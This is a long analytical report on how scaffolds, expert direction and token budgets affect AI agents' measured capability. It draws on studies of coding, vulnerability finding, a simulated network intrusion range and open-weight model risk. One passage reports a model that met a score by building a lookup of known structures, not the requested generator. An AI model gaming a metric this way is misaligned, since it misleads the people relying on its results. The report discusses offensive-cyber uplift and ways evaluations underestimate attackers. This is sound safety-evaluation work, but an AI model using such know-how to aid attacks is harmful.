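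The scaffolds also had different tools. Both planning scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor, while the simple loop had a web browser and no editor. In Starace's statistical model of the results, the two planning scaffolds were almost equally far ahead of the simple loop for Opus, so their shared tools may have produced much of the gap. This matters less to an evaluator than to someone studying agent design, because tools are part of a workflow too.

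The more serious limitation is that Starace turned off the models' reasoning mode to control costs. A reasoning model normally works through a plan before it acts, so the planning scaffolds may have restored planning that the experiment had removed. Liu and Han found some evidence for this with a small Qwen model. Turning off reasoning lowered its success rate by 11 points in a minimal scaffold but raised it by 2 to 3 points in two fuller ones. This moved the minimal scaffold from the best of the three to the worst. With only 45 tasks, some of the change could be luck.

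Hu and colleagues also turned reasoning off for all ten of their models. Two of the studies that found large gains for strong models therefore used a setting that few serious attackers would choose. Turning reasoning off can't explain all of the large effects, though, because Li and colleagues set reasoning to high in every scaffold and still found some of the largest differences.

### Whether stronger models need less help

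The best evidence that the effect shrinks comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software. The table combines figures that Starace cites from Pimpale and colleagues, figures that Hu and colleagues took from the public leaderboard, and a result from Liu and Han.

| Model | Weaker setup | Stronger setup | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33% | 62% | 29 points |
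| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 66% | 14 points |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 65% | 70% | 5 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93% | 95% | 2 points |

These rows compare different setups, and the last one omits some of the hardest tasks, so the exact figures are not comparable. The overall decline is still clear. Opus 5.5 had almost nothing left to gain because it solved nearly every task in each of the three scaffolds. But the gain had already fallen to 5 points with Claude 4 Sonnet, which still failed about a third of the tasks, so a ceiling on scores can't be the only reason for the decline.

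Hu and colleagues suggest another explanation, that developers have paid so much attention to this kind of bug fixing that they may have trained their models specifically for it. A model that has been trained on a routine thousands of times doesn't need a scaffold to guide it. In their experiment on a related benchmark, a fuller scaffold added about 6 points for the weakest Qwen model, 2.7 for the strongest Qwen model, and less than one for the strongest DeepSeek model.

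They found the opposite on ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild a whole program from scratch, often tens of thousands of lines. The weaker models gained little or nothing from the fuller scaffold, and only the newest could use it consistently. The strongest Qwen model scored 42.9 with the minimal scaffold, 51.7 with OpenCode and 52.3 with Claude Code. On GitTaskBench, a collection of varied tasks that use existing code, models also benefited only once they were strong enough.

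The same effect can produce both patterns. Suppose a better workflow triples the odds of success on every task. A model that succeeds 5% of the time rises to about 14%, a gain of 9 percentage points. A model at 50% rises to 75%, a gain of 25 points, and a model at 95% rises to about 98%, a gain of 3. The gain is largest in the middle even though the odds triple each time. As models improve at a given task, the measured gain from the workflow should therefore first grow and then shrink.

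This fits much of the evidence on model strength. Strong models are near the top of the curve on Starace's easier questions and the familiar coding benchmarks, and nearer the middle on harder questions and whole programs. At the bottom, results are too close to zero for the choice of scaffold to make much difference. DeepSeek V4 Pro completed between 3% and 10% of Li and colleagues' hard command-line tasks, and its best and worst scaffolds were only 6 points apart.

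If current models almost never complete a dangerous task, small differences between scaffolds are poor evidence that the differences will stay small with the next model. The workflow could matter much more once a model is good enough to succeed half the time.

Recent results also indicate that scaffolds still matter for the best models. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can work out how unfamiliar interactive environments operate. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models, scored 100% with a setup adapted for the company's models and 70.3% with the standard one. The 30-point difference might have been larger on a harder test, because 100% is the maximum. The comparison covers only one benchmark and is not a controlled study of what changed between the setups. Still, an evaluator who used only the standard setup would have reported that the model failed almost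 a third of the test.

Public leaderboards contain similar gaps. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.4% on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 in Google's own scaffold and 80.2% in one called TongAgents. Teams that submit to a leaderboard have an incentive to tune their scaffolds to the benchmark, and nobody held the other conditions constant, so leaderboards are unsuitable for isolating the effect of scaffold design. However, a determined attacker would tune a scaffold in the same way.

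### Tokens and money

Unequal token budgets could also explain the large differences, but the evidence gives this limited support. Scaffolds differ enormously in token use, and those that use more tokens are often no better.

Vats and Golev found that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, another open-source scaffold. Their success rates differed by 2 points with one model and 8 with the other. OpenCode sent far more text to the model in each turn but did not take many more turns. Differences in how the scaffolds count tokens may also explain some of the gap. Liu and Han, who calculated costs from one price list per model, found a smaller spread. On one model, the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, with no detectable gain. On others, the costs differed by less than 10%.

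In *ShellBench*, Claude Code had the lowest average score and was nearly the most expensive scaffold. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra completed 60% of the hard command-line tasks in Pi at $4.66 per task and 52% in DeepSeek's scaffold at $19.94. METR raised its token limit for Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million to check whether the limit had held the scaffold back, but the measured time horizon barely changed. Liu and Han also cite a study by Ben Sghaier and colleagues in which 35 successive releases of one scaffold, tested with a fixed model, nearly doubled token use and brought no significant improvement.

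Tight limits on time or context, however, can change the results. Arjmandi stopped each run after 20 minutes, and 22 of the 81 runs that hit this limit had already produced a correct solution. Counting every unfinished run as a failure would have missed these solutions. Liu and Han cite work by Lewis in which better management of the model's memory nearly doubled a small model's score when the model could read only about 20,000 tokens at a time. A scaffold that uses tokens efficiently is most valuable to somebody with little computing power or a small model.

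A cheaper scaffold can also succeed more often overall if the operator can afford several attempts. In *ShellBench*, the average configuration passed 44% of single attempts, but 61% of the time it succeeded at least once in three attempts. That 17-point gain is larger than most differences between scaffolds. If one scaffold costs a third as much as another and works equally well on each attempt, an attacker who can recognize a success would do better with the cheaper one. Comparing single-attempt success rates would miss this advantage.

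### From ordinary coding to dangerous tasks

These experiments measure the effect of workflow on tasks that are legal, common and easy to score. The results may not carry over to dangerous tasks for several reasons, most of which suggest that the effect would be larger.

Bug fixing is probably the kind of work AI agents have practiced most. The tasks usually come with a written description of the problem and a working program in which to test a solution, so an agent with a command line and a way to run tests already has most of what it needs. A network attack involves much more uncertainty, and the agent may get no useful message when something fails. If success depends heavily on whether the scaffold returns failures in a usable form, as Li and colleagues found, a scaffold that interprets obscure failures for the model could help more with network attacks than with bug fixing. Incalmo's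 large gain came on network attacks, although its software did much of the work itself.

Published benchmarks can also make the scaffold look less important, because a model that can look up the answer or has memorized it in training doesn't need a good workflow. In Liu and Han's early runs, which allowed internet access, 71% of attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix, so they discarded those runs and cut off the connection. Zheng and colleagues found that some test environments still contained the later history of the code, including the answers. After they removed it, Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by 8 points. However, Arjmandi found no average difference between scaffolds on private repository tasks and contest problems published after the models' training data ended, so leaked answers can't be the main reason for the small effects.

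There is little direct evidence on security. Vats and Golev's 50 tasks included six on security, forensics and data recovery. On these, the three scaffolds succeeded in 1, 2 and 2 of 12 attempts each (8%, 17% and 17%). These numbers are too small to support any conclusion about the scaffolds.

The other major limitation is that nearly all of the studies compare one general-purpose scaffold with another. Claude Code, OpenCode and their competitors have different tools and instructions, but each is built to handle almost any job, and none contains what an expert knows about a particular task. Finding little difference between two general scaffolds doesn't mean that a specialist's workflow would add little to either. The experiments also don't vary how somebody divides a large job into parts or writes the acceptance tests, the two steps that matter most in specification-driven development.

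Hu and colleagues came closest to testing this kind of knowledge. They added one component at a time to a minimal scaffold and measured the effect on ProgramBench with two strong models.

| Component added | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Helpers designed for this task | +5.9 points | +4.5 points |
| Better tools for reading and editing files | +4.6 points | +3.5 points |
| A running to-do list | Small gain | Small gain |
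| General software-engineering helpers | Loss | Loss |
| Automatic shortening of the agent's history | −4.9 points | −3.9 points |
| All components together | +7.4 points | +6.2 points |

The helpers are separate agents that do part of the work and report back. The general ones had roles that would suit any software project, such as requirements analysis and code generation. The task-specific ones studied how the original program behaved, compared it with the new version and reviewed the result before submission. Both kinds divided up the work, but only the task-specific helpers, which were designed by people who understood the task, raised the score. The complete version used only 7% to 16% more input tokens than the minimal scaffold, so extra computing is unlikely to explain most of the gain.

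However, a gain of 6 points is moderate, and the helpers encoded fairly obvious knowledge about how to copy a program. Hu and colleagues also limited each run to 300 steps instead of the benchmark's usual 1,000. A workflow that spends more steps on checking might have gained more with all 1,000.

Naresh Jain tested written specifications directly, with ten runs in each condition. A cheaper model passed 3 of 10 runs without a specification and all 10 with one, while a stronger model gained nothing. If the runs were independent, chance would produce a difference as large as the cheaper model's only about 0.3% of the time. The test is too small to show whether the result holds for larger or harder jobs. A specification adds little when a strong model can already do the job, as with scaffolds on familiar coding tasks. Specifications might therefore help most when the model is cheap or weak relative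 to the job, as it could be for a criminal running an open-weight model at home.

Neither experiment resembles VoidLink, where one person spent about a week correcting specifications and testing what the agent built. The general scaffold comparisons resemble it even less because they involve no person. METR points out that Claude Code and Codex are mostly for interactive use, with somebody checking the work, while its own tests had no human input. GPT-5 sometimes ended a run in Codex by offering to do more if the user wanted, although there was no user. Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan in Claude Code, identified its solution as poor only at the last step, and submitted it anyway. A knowledgeable person watching the work could have told it to start again.

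## How much of a result comes from the expert's direction

It can take years of experience to know when to tell an agent to start again, even though the instruction itself is only one sentence. If the work then succeeds, the finished product doesn't show how much came from the model and how much from the person who stepped in.

Suppose the photo-sharing app crashes whenever someone uploads a large picture. An expert tells the agent that the app is loading the whole file into memory and should process it in pieces. The agent makes the change in a minute and the crashes stop. The model wrote all the code, but the expert had already solved most of the problem. An evaluator who recorded that the model fixed the bug would overstate what it could do for somebody without that insight. If the evaluator instead tested the model alone and it failed, the result would understate what the expert and the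 model could do together.

Specifications raise the same difficulty on a larger scale, because one that names the software library, lists every function and gives the correct output for 20 test cases leaves the model much less to work out than a one-line request does. Splitting a hard problem into parts can also supply part of the answer, because choosing where to split it is often how an expert solves it.

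In the notation used earlier, this knowledge starts out as part of h, the operator. It becomes part of w, the workflow, once the expert writes it down and somebody else reuses it, as analysts did with VoidLink's specifications. The boundary between the two can therefore move without any change in the knowledge.

### The flaw that eight models found

In April 2026, this attribution problem led to a public argument about software security. On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted-access model, and reported that it had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in important software. One of the company's main examples was a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, which Anthropic said Mythos had found and exploited without human help.

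AISLE, a security company, then tested whether much smaller models could find the same flaw. As Fort describes in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, the company gave eight small or cheap models only the function that contained the flaw, explained what the function did and which data came from outside, and asked them to look for security problems. Each model got one request and no tools. All eight found the flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens.

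Fort, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, concluded that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model". A moat is a business advantage that competitors can't easily copy. On this view, the valuable part is the security expertise people build into the workflow, and many different models can do the rest.

A second flaw from Anthropic's announcement was harder. When AISLE gave the models the relevant code, only one of the eight worked out the full problem, and another got partway. Qwen3 32B, which had analyzed the FreeBSD flaw well, labeled this code safe. So the choice of model made a large difference even after an expert had selected the code. Fort explains that ability in this field is "jagged", with no model best at everything. In a third test, on a simple program that looked flawed but wasn't, some small models beat much larger ones.

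The most useful test came after a reader, Chase Brower, gave one of the small models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function and pointed out on X that it still reported a flaw. AISLE then ran six of the models three times on the flawed version and three times on the repaired one. All six caught the flaw every time, but they also raised false alarms in 12 of the 18 runs on repaired code. Only OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was right in every run. Three models reported a flaw in all six of their runs, so their answers contained no information about whether the flaw was there.

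A false-alarm rate like that would make a model nearly useless for searching. Suppose that 35 of 35,000 files contain a serious flaw, and that a model catches all 35 but wrongly flags two-thirds of the others. That is about 23,300 false alarms, or more than 600 for each real flaw. The rate on ordinary code is probably lower, since the repaired function closely resembles a flawed one. Fort treats the false alarms as further evidence that the system matters, because it has to catch them. They also show that the original result of eight out of eight was weak evidence of what most of these models could do without such a system.

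### Who chose the code

Isolating the function may have been the hard part. FreeBSD's kernel, the core of the operating system, has roughly 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code. AISLE knew where to look because Anthropic had already published the finding. Fort acknowledges that the tests did not cover discovery from start to finish, but argues that a well-designed workflow would isolate the right code anyway.

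That is plausible, but it matters whether people or the model do the isolating. In Anthropic's search, Claude first rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw, and the search began with the highest-rated files. People came up with the rating step and the model supplied the judgment, whereas people supplied both in AISLE's first tests.

AISLE responded by building a scanner of about 1,700 lines that examines every file in the same way, which Fort describes in *System Over Model*. A cheap model writes a short security briefing on the file, and a second request uses the briefing to look for flaws. Several rounds of skeptical review are then meant to discard false alarms. The model never runs code or decides which file to read next, and its only access to the rest of the codebase is through a text search.

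AISLE first tried the scanner on the file that contained the showcased flaw. Three models were in both this test and the earlier one with the isolated function. The table shows how many of three runs each model got right.

| Model | Flawed function | Repaired function | Flawed file, in scanner | Repaired file, in scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
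| Qwen3 32B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

In the scanner, GPT-OSS-20B stopped raising false alarms about the repaired code but missed the flaw once. This improvement may not be due to the workflow alone, though it looks large, because two other things changed. The models had to read a 1,653-line file instead of one function, and a result on the repaired file apparently counted as correct if the scanner didn't report this particular flaw, even if it raised false alarms about other parts of the file. Qwen3 did worse overall in the scanner, perhaps because the file was harder to analyze. All of these differences are imprecise because each condition had only three runs.

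The company then scanned the entire FreeBSD kernel with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model at the time. Hundreds of reported flaws survived the automatic review. AISLE ranked them by confidence and used coding assistants to examine the top 30 to 40, several of which were real. FreeBSD's maintainers had confirmed at least one when Fort wrote, and their security team was investigating another that had apparently been in the code for 26 years. All of this work, including a scan of a second operating system and the tests of six models, cost less than $100 in model fees.

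This is a good reply to the claim that someone must first point the model to the right code, because nobody did that here. AISLE's staff still provided expert direction, though. They wrote prompts with examples of common kinds of flaw, designed the review rounds and decided what to do with the findings that passed them. The coding assistants used in the last step may also have run on much stronger models than GPT-5.4-nano.

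The full scan also did not replicate Anthropic's result. Because the scanner reads each file independently, it should detect the showcased flaw about as often in a full scan as it did in the test on one file, but a reviewer would still have to notice that report among hundreds of others. Anthropic also reported that Mythos turned the flaw into a working attack, and AISLE did not try to reproduce that attack from start to finish. In its earlier tests, AISLE gave the small models expert direction by identifying one practical obstacle and explaining it to them, then asked how they would get past it. None came up with Mythos's solution, and nobody ran the alternatives they suggested.

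Fort acknowledges that when AISLE tried the scanner on flaws the company had previously found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, it reliably caught only a handful, and there were some that no model caught. The choice of model also affected results within the same workflow. On the flaw that the models caught most often, GPT-5.4 succeeded in all three runs, while the smaller GPT-5.4-nano succeeded in one.

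AISLE builds and runs a system that finds and repairs flaws using models from several companies, so it benefits commercially if customers believe that the system matters most. Anthropic sells models and has the opposite interest. AISLE published its transcripts and the scanner's code, so others can check the individual results. But it never ran Mythos in the scanner or compared GPT-5.4-nano with and without the scanner on the full kernel. The experiments show that cheap models in a good workflow can find real flaws, but they don't establish that the system contributes more than the model.

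Booz Allen, a consulting firm that also has a commercial stake, makes a similar argument in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026). The report argues that testing models in isolation understates the risk, and that evaluations increasingly need to assess the model, scaffold, tools and degree of autonomy together. But it also warns that a leading model can now carry out an entire attack on a real network on its own. If so, less of the result depends on an expert's direction.

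### Zero Energy

The best evidence that some models no longer need an expert's direction comes from a cyber range, a simulated network built for testing attacks. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest range in every completed run, without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

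Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the range and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. The institute had planted a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges, but it planted none in this one, so the models couldn't benefit from a designer's idea of how an attack should go.

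| Model | Completed runs with a success | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault ended a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. If the runs were independent, 12 successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, which would still be very high for a network with no planted weakness.

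The Astra models also did some of the work that AISLE's staff had done for AISLE's models. CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that both Astra models carried out "original and experimental security research", which the institute had not seen before. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools. Deciding what to investigate next is a large part of what an expert contributes to a workflow.

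Some conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The institute turned off OpenAI's cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe what the public could get from the released product. The range had automated defenses but no security team to watch for intruders and respond. It was also smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search.

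Thesis9 reports that, because of a mistake in the setup, the models started with more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no login credentials, but their position was similar to that of an attacker who already had a foothold. For attribution, this is similar to AISLE choosing the function, because someone other than the model had done part of the job. The next version of the range will separately test starting from outside and starting with a foothold. Until then, the result is much better evidence about moving through a network than about getting into one.

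These conditions affect the success rates, but they are less likely to explain the difference between the models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and its successors succeeded every time. That gap is larger than the 85 points Incalmo's layer added for Sonnet 4, although the tasks were different. The gap is hard to reconcile with a general claim that the system matters more than the model.

It also does not show what an expert could have done with the weaker model. The institute noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. It did not test the model with an expert directing the work, which might have raised the success rate from zero to a substantial level. The two Astra models already had a 100% success rate, so expert direction could not have raised it, but it might still have saved many of the 15 hours in a typical run.

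Other tests found a smaller difference between the same generations of models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates cyber capability, compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. The newer model's success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy tasks, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the most difficult tasks. The gain from changing models therefore ranged from 0 to 49 percentage points, depending on the difficulty. Both models failed enough tasks to leave plenty of room for a knowledgeable operator to help, but this comparison doesn't measure how much one would.

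The amount of expert direction a model needs can also affect the risk rating its developer gives it. One of OpenAI's criteria for its highest cyber risk level, as Thesis9 describes it, is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target when given only a high-level goal. The institute said its results supported OpenAI's decision to place the Astra models at that level. A model that needed an expert's plan to do this would not meet the criterion, though it might meet another, and it could still be very dangerous in the expert's hands.

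### What a fuller description adds

Neither AISLE nor the Zero Energy test varied how detailed the instructions were. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), an experiment from the AI Security Institute and SecureBio, came closer. It asked coding agents to rebuild three AI tools that researchers use in biology, giving some agents only the abstract of the paper describing a tool and others the full paper. Each agent had 12 hours, one graphics processor and no internet access. The score is the rebuilt tool's performance on one chosen measure, as a percentage of the original's.

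The clearest results concern ProteinMPNN, a tool that designs protein sequences. The table gives the average of three runs for each model.

| Model | Abstract only | Full paper | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 101.0% | 109.5% | 8.5 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.1% | 90.5% | 8.4 points |
| Kimi K3 | 87.1% | 92.0% | 4.9 points |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 67.9% | 76.7% | 8.8 points |
| Average | 84.5% | 92.2% | 7.7 points |

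(Scores above 100% mean that the agent did better than the original on this one measure, not that it built a better tool overall.)

All four models did better with the full paper than with only the abstract, but the differences between models were larger than this gain. Claude Opus 5 with only the abstract beat every other model with the full paper. It was also the only model whose runs with the paper all scored higher than its runs without it. The other models' scores varied too much between runs for three attempts to give a reliable estimate.

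The paper had no clear benefit on the other two tools. On a tool for designing molecules, every model scored about 100% with or without the paper. On the most complex tool, which generates protein structures, no agent clearly succeeded, and the scores varied too much for Muthupandiyan and colleagues to conclude whether the paper helped.

The gain of about 8 points measures the value of extra technical detail, which is only part of what a good specification provides. The agents with just an abstract already had the correct training data, a clear goal and a way to measure their progress toward it. Those are major parts of a specification, and in a real project an expert might have had to supply them. The experiment also didn't test decomposition or expert correction during the work.

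Some of the models may also have learned the paper's contents in training. A model that checked the transcripts for remembered details flagged 17 of the 24 ProteinMPNN attempts, though it rated many of these as only suggestive. Withholding the paper makes less difference if the agent remembers it, so the measured benefit would be smaller than for a new or secret project, whose specification might contain information no model had seen.

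More detail can also hinder an agent. When the team ran ProteinMPNN's original training code under the same 12-hour limit, it reached 89% of the published performance, less than Claude Opus 5 achieved from the abstract. The developers had designed that code for different conditions. Muthupandiyan and colleagues suggest that a full paper may lead an agent to follow the original method too closely when it has less time and computing power. An expert who understood the method could tell the agent what to change.

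An expert might also contribute by catching work that scores well but doesn't do the assigned job. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100% on the most complex tool, but when the researchers examined the output, they found that the model had built a way to look up known protein structures instead of a tool that generated new ones. Someone who relied only on the score would have accepted the work, whereas an informed reviewer could have rejected it and asked for another attempt.

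Detailed instructions can also lead a model toward the answer the person giving them expects. Alizadeh et al. tested whether coding agents could reproduce published social science results. Giving an agent the original paper modestly improved its performance but introduced bias on tasks where reproduction was impossible. AISLE may have had a milder version of this problem. Fort thinks AISLE's prompt probably encouraged models to report a flaw. A test of expert direction therefore needs some tasks where the expected answer is wrong.

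### Dividing the credit

Even with perfect measurements, it may be impossible to say how much of a success came from the model and how much from the workflow. Here are invented success rates for a task, with the operator held constant:

| | Without the workflow | With the workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 5% | 20% |
| Strong model | 25% | 70% |

Using the strong model and the workflow together raises success from 5% to 70%, a gain of 65 points. An analyst can divide those points between the model and the workflow by starting with the weak model alone and adding one improvement at a time.

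If the strong model is added first, success rises from 5% to 25%, so the model is credited with 20 points. Adding the workflow then raises success to 70%, so the workflow is credited with 45. If the workflow is added first, it raises success from 5% to 20% and is credited with only 15 points, leaving 50 for the strong model.

| Order | Points for the model | Points for the workflow |
|---|---|---|
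| Model first | 20 | 45 |
| Workflow first | 50 | 15 |
| Average | 35 | 30 |

From the same four measurements, one analyst could correctly report that the workflow produced 69% of the improvement, and another that the model produced 77%.

Averaging the two orders gives the model 35 points and the workflow 30. Game theorists call this average the *Shapley value*, and it has the advantage of treating both factors alike. On its own, the strong model adds 20 points and the workflow adds 15. The other 30 of the 65 points are the interaction, which appears only when the two are together. The average gives half of the interaction to each factor, which is a reasonable convention but not one the data require.

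The average also depends on where the comparison starts. Suppose the weak model is replaced with one that never succeeds, with or without the workflow. The average now attributes 47.5 points to the model and 22.5 to the workflow, even though the strong model and the workflow are unchanged and still reach 70% together. An evaluator could therefore make a workflow look more or less important just by choosing a different baseline model.

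The workflow helps the strong model more in percentage points but less as a multiple, so even the direction of the interaction depends on the scale. Adding the separate gains from the strong model and the workflow would give a success rate of only 40%, while the combination reaches 70%. Multiplying the gains would give 100%, because the strong model multiplies the weak model's success rate by five and the workflow multiplies it by four.

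When the workflow and the model interact, a statement like "the workflow, rather than the weights, caused the uplift" is ill-defined. Removing the workflow reduces the result by 45 points, and removing the strong model reduces it by 50. These losses add up to 95 points, more than the entire gain, because both include the 30 points that require the combination. Those 30 points can't be attributed to either factor alone.

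The division is much less arbitrary when there is little interaction. In the ProteinMPNN results, moving from Qwen3.8-2.4T to Claude Opus 5 added 33.1 points with the abstract and 32.8 with the full paper. Providing the full paper instead of the abstract added 8.8 points for Qwen and 8.5 for Opus. On average, the model therefore accounts for about 33 points and the paper for about 9, whichever is changed first. However, Qwen's scores varied widely between runs, so the noise could hide a real interaction.

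AISLE's tests and Zero Energy each fill in only part of such a table. AISLE mostly tested weak models with the workflow, while the AI Security Institute compared weaker and stronger models without an expert directing them. METR's fixed-task pilot compared two models with people directing both. None of them can show how much of the result came from the expert's direction, and combining their numbers wouldn't help because the tasks were different.

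The relevant difference is easier to define for a particular decision, such as whether to release the strong model. If the workflow is already public, the release raises success from 20% to 70%. If nobody has developed the workflow yet, the release raises success from 5% to 25%, an increase of only 20 points. Publishing the workflow later would then add another 45 points, compared with 15 without the strong model.

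## Whether a test before release can bound later workflows

In that example, a test run before anyone had the workflow would have put the strong model at 25%, and the same weights would later reach 70%. A developer who tests a model only once, before release, is therefore predicting how it will perform with workflows that nobody has built and token budgets that few people can yet afford. Supporters of testing before release think good testers will find most of the later gains and a safety margin can cover the rest. Critics think the later gains could be larger than any margin a developer would accept.

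A bad forecast does the most damage with an open-weight model, which nobody can recall. Once the weights are public, the developer also permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users or improve the safeguards, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains. (AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute.)

### Kimi K3

The developer of an open-weight model may also leave very little time to test it. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. On July 23, CAISI (2026) and its British counterpart published a joint assessment of the model's cyber capability, which they called preliminary.

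K3 was tested on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. With up to 100 million tokens per attempt, K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model as of June, averaged step 11, and the best American models averaged step 28.5. A second benchmark used 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome on any of them, while the best models achieved it on an average of 20.

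The institutes said they could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted K3. They gave the token limit but described no attempt to fine-tune K3 or fit a scaffold to it. Refusals probably don't explain K3's lower scores, since the institutes had turned off the American models' safeguards and K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the tasks.

AISI was more explicit about GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two other open-weight models it tested. It had not pursued any elicitation specific to them, so its results "likely slightly" underestimated their abilities, though "slightly" is hard to check. AISI also acknowledged that when a model stalls in one of these networks, the record of steps doesn't show whether it lacked the hacking skill or couldn't keep a long job on track. A better workflow might help a lot with the second problem. K3 in particular seems sensitive to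 its scaffold, since it lost dozens of runs to one editing error in Li and colleagues' comparison.

For a decision about publishing weights, the single complete success matters more than the average. It shows that K3 can attack a small, weakly defended network by itself once somebody has given it initial access. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%, and that range applies only to the workflow the institutes used. The assessment therefore gives a lower limit on what people can do with K3. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later published the weights, so other people can now test how much more K3 can do.

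### Scores as curves

Token budgets are the part of a later workflow that testers can most easily explore in advance. Until late 2025 they had little reason to, because most models got stuck or lost track of their work long before the tokens ran out. UK AISI found that cyber models since November 2025 could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested how general this was by running six models on five sets of tasks outside cybersecurity and adding the institute's existing cyber results for an overlapping group of models. The six models were released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each ran in the same simple scaffold, which summarized earlier work when the record grew too long and let the model submit up to 999 answers. Each point on the resulting curve is the share of runs that had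 succeeded within a given number of tokens.

| Tasks | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in this study | Average gain past the usual limit | Models still improving at the new limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | All 6 |
| Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | Mixed |
| Research-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | Mostly the newer ones |
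| Expert-knowledge questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 1 of 6 without feedback |
| Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | None |
| Hacking puzzles | – | 50 million | – | All 10 |
| The Last Ones | – | 100 million | – | 3 of 5 |

The gain in mathematics varied a lot between models and comes from only 12 problems.

A small gain can still mean that performance rises steeply with the token budget, if the budget has barely grown. On the command-line tasks, the new limit was only 1.4 times the usual one, so a gain of 1.3 points works out at about 9 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. The same calculation for software engineering gives about 1 point.

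McFadyen and colleagues used this kind of slope to judge whether a curve had flattened:

Slope at the limit = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

They treated a slope below 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens as nearly flat. Suppose a model solves 40% of tasks with 25 million tokens and 43% with 50 million. Its slope is about 10, so the reported 43% is a lower limit, and more tokens would probably raise the score. If the model had instead gone from 40% to 40.2%, its slope would be about 0.7, and more tokens would add very little *in that workflow*.

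A curve can flatten for several reasons. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability, while the much stronger Mythos Preview leveled off with most of the attack complete. A curve can also flatten because the scaffold limits the number of turns or manages the model's memory badly, and a later scaffold might remove that plateau. Even a perfectly flat curve therefore can't bound what a different workflow would achieve, although it does rule out the easiest way for an attacker to improve on the test's result.

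The curves also count a run as a success if any of its submissions was right, which assumes that somebody can recognize the correct one. In half of the runs outside cybersecurity, the scaffold gave the model feedback on whether each answer was correct. On the expert-knowledge questions, repeated submissions added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. A large token budget should therefore help less in laboratory biology, where feedback is slow, than in hacking.

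### Why newer models gain more

AISI's summary of this research, *More compute, more capability*, estimates how much capability tests miss when they fix a token limit. It uses a model's time horizon, here the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the strongest models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14.

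Newer models gained more from the larger token budget than older ones did. The trend in time horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, which shortens the doubling time by more than a third. An evaluator who kept the 2.5 million limit would therefore underestimate both how capable the newest model was and how fast models were improving.

A token limit also cuts off long tasks first. AISI compared 78 hacking puzzles with 211 software tasks from METR and found that the fewest tokens any agent needed rose roughly in line with the time a person would take. An hour of human work took millions of tokens, and AISI estimates that a week of work would take billions. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so every model would have failed it under a cap of 2.5 million, regardless of skill.

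UK AISI has kept the low limit for some purposes, because without it the newest models succeed so often on the institute's narrower tasks that it can't calculate a time horizon. The limit is meant to keep models comparable, not to find the most an attacker could do.

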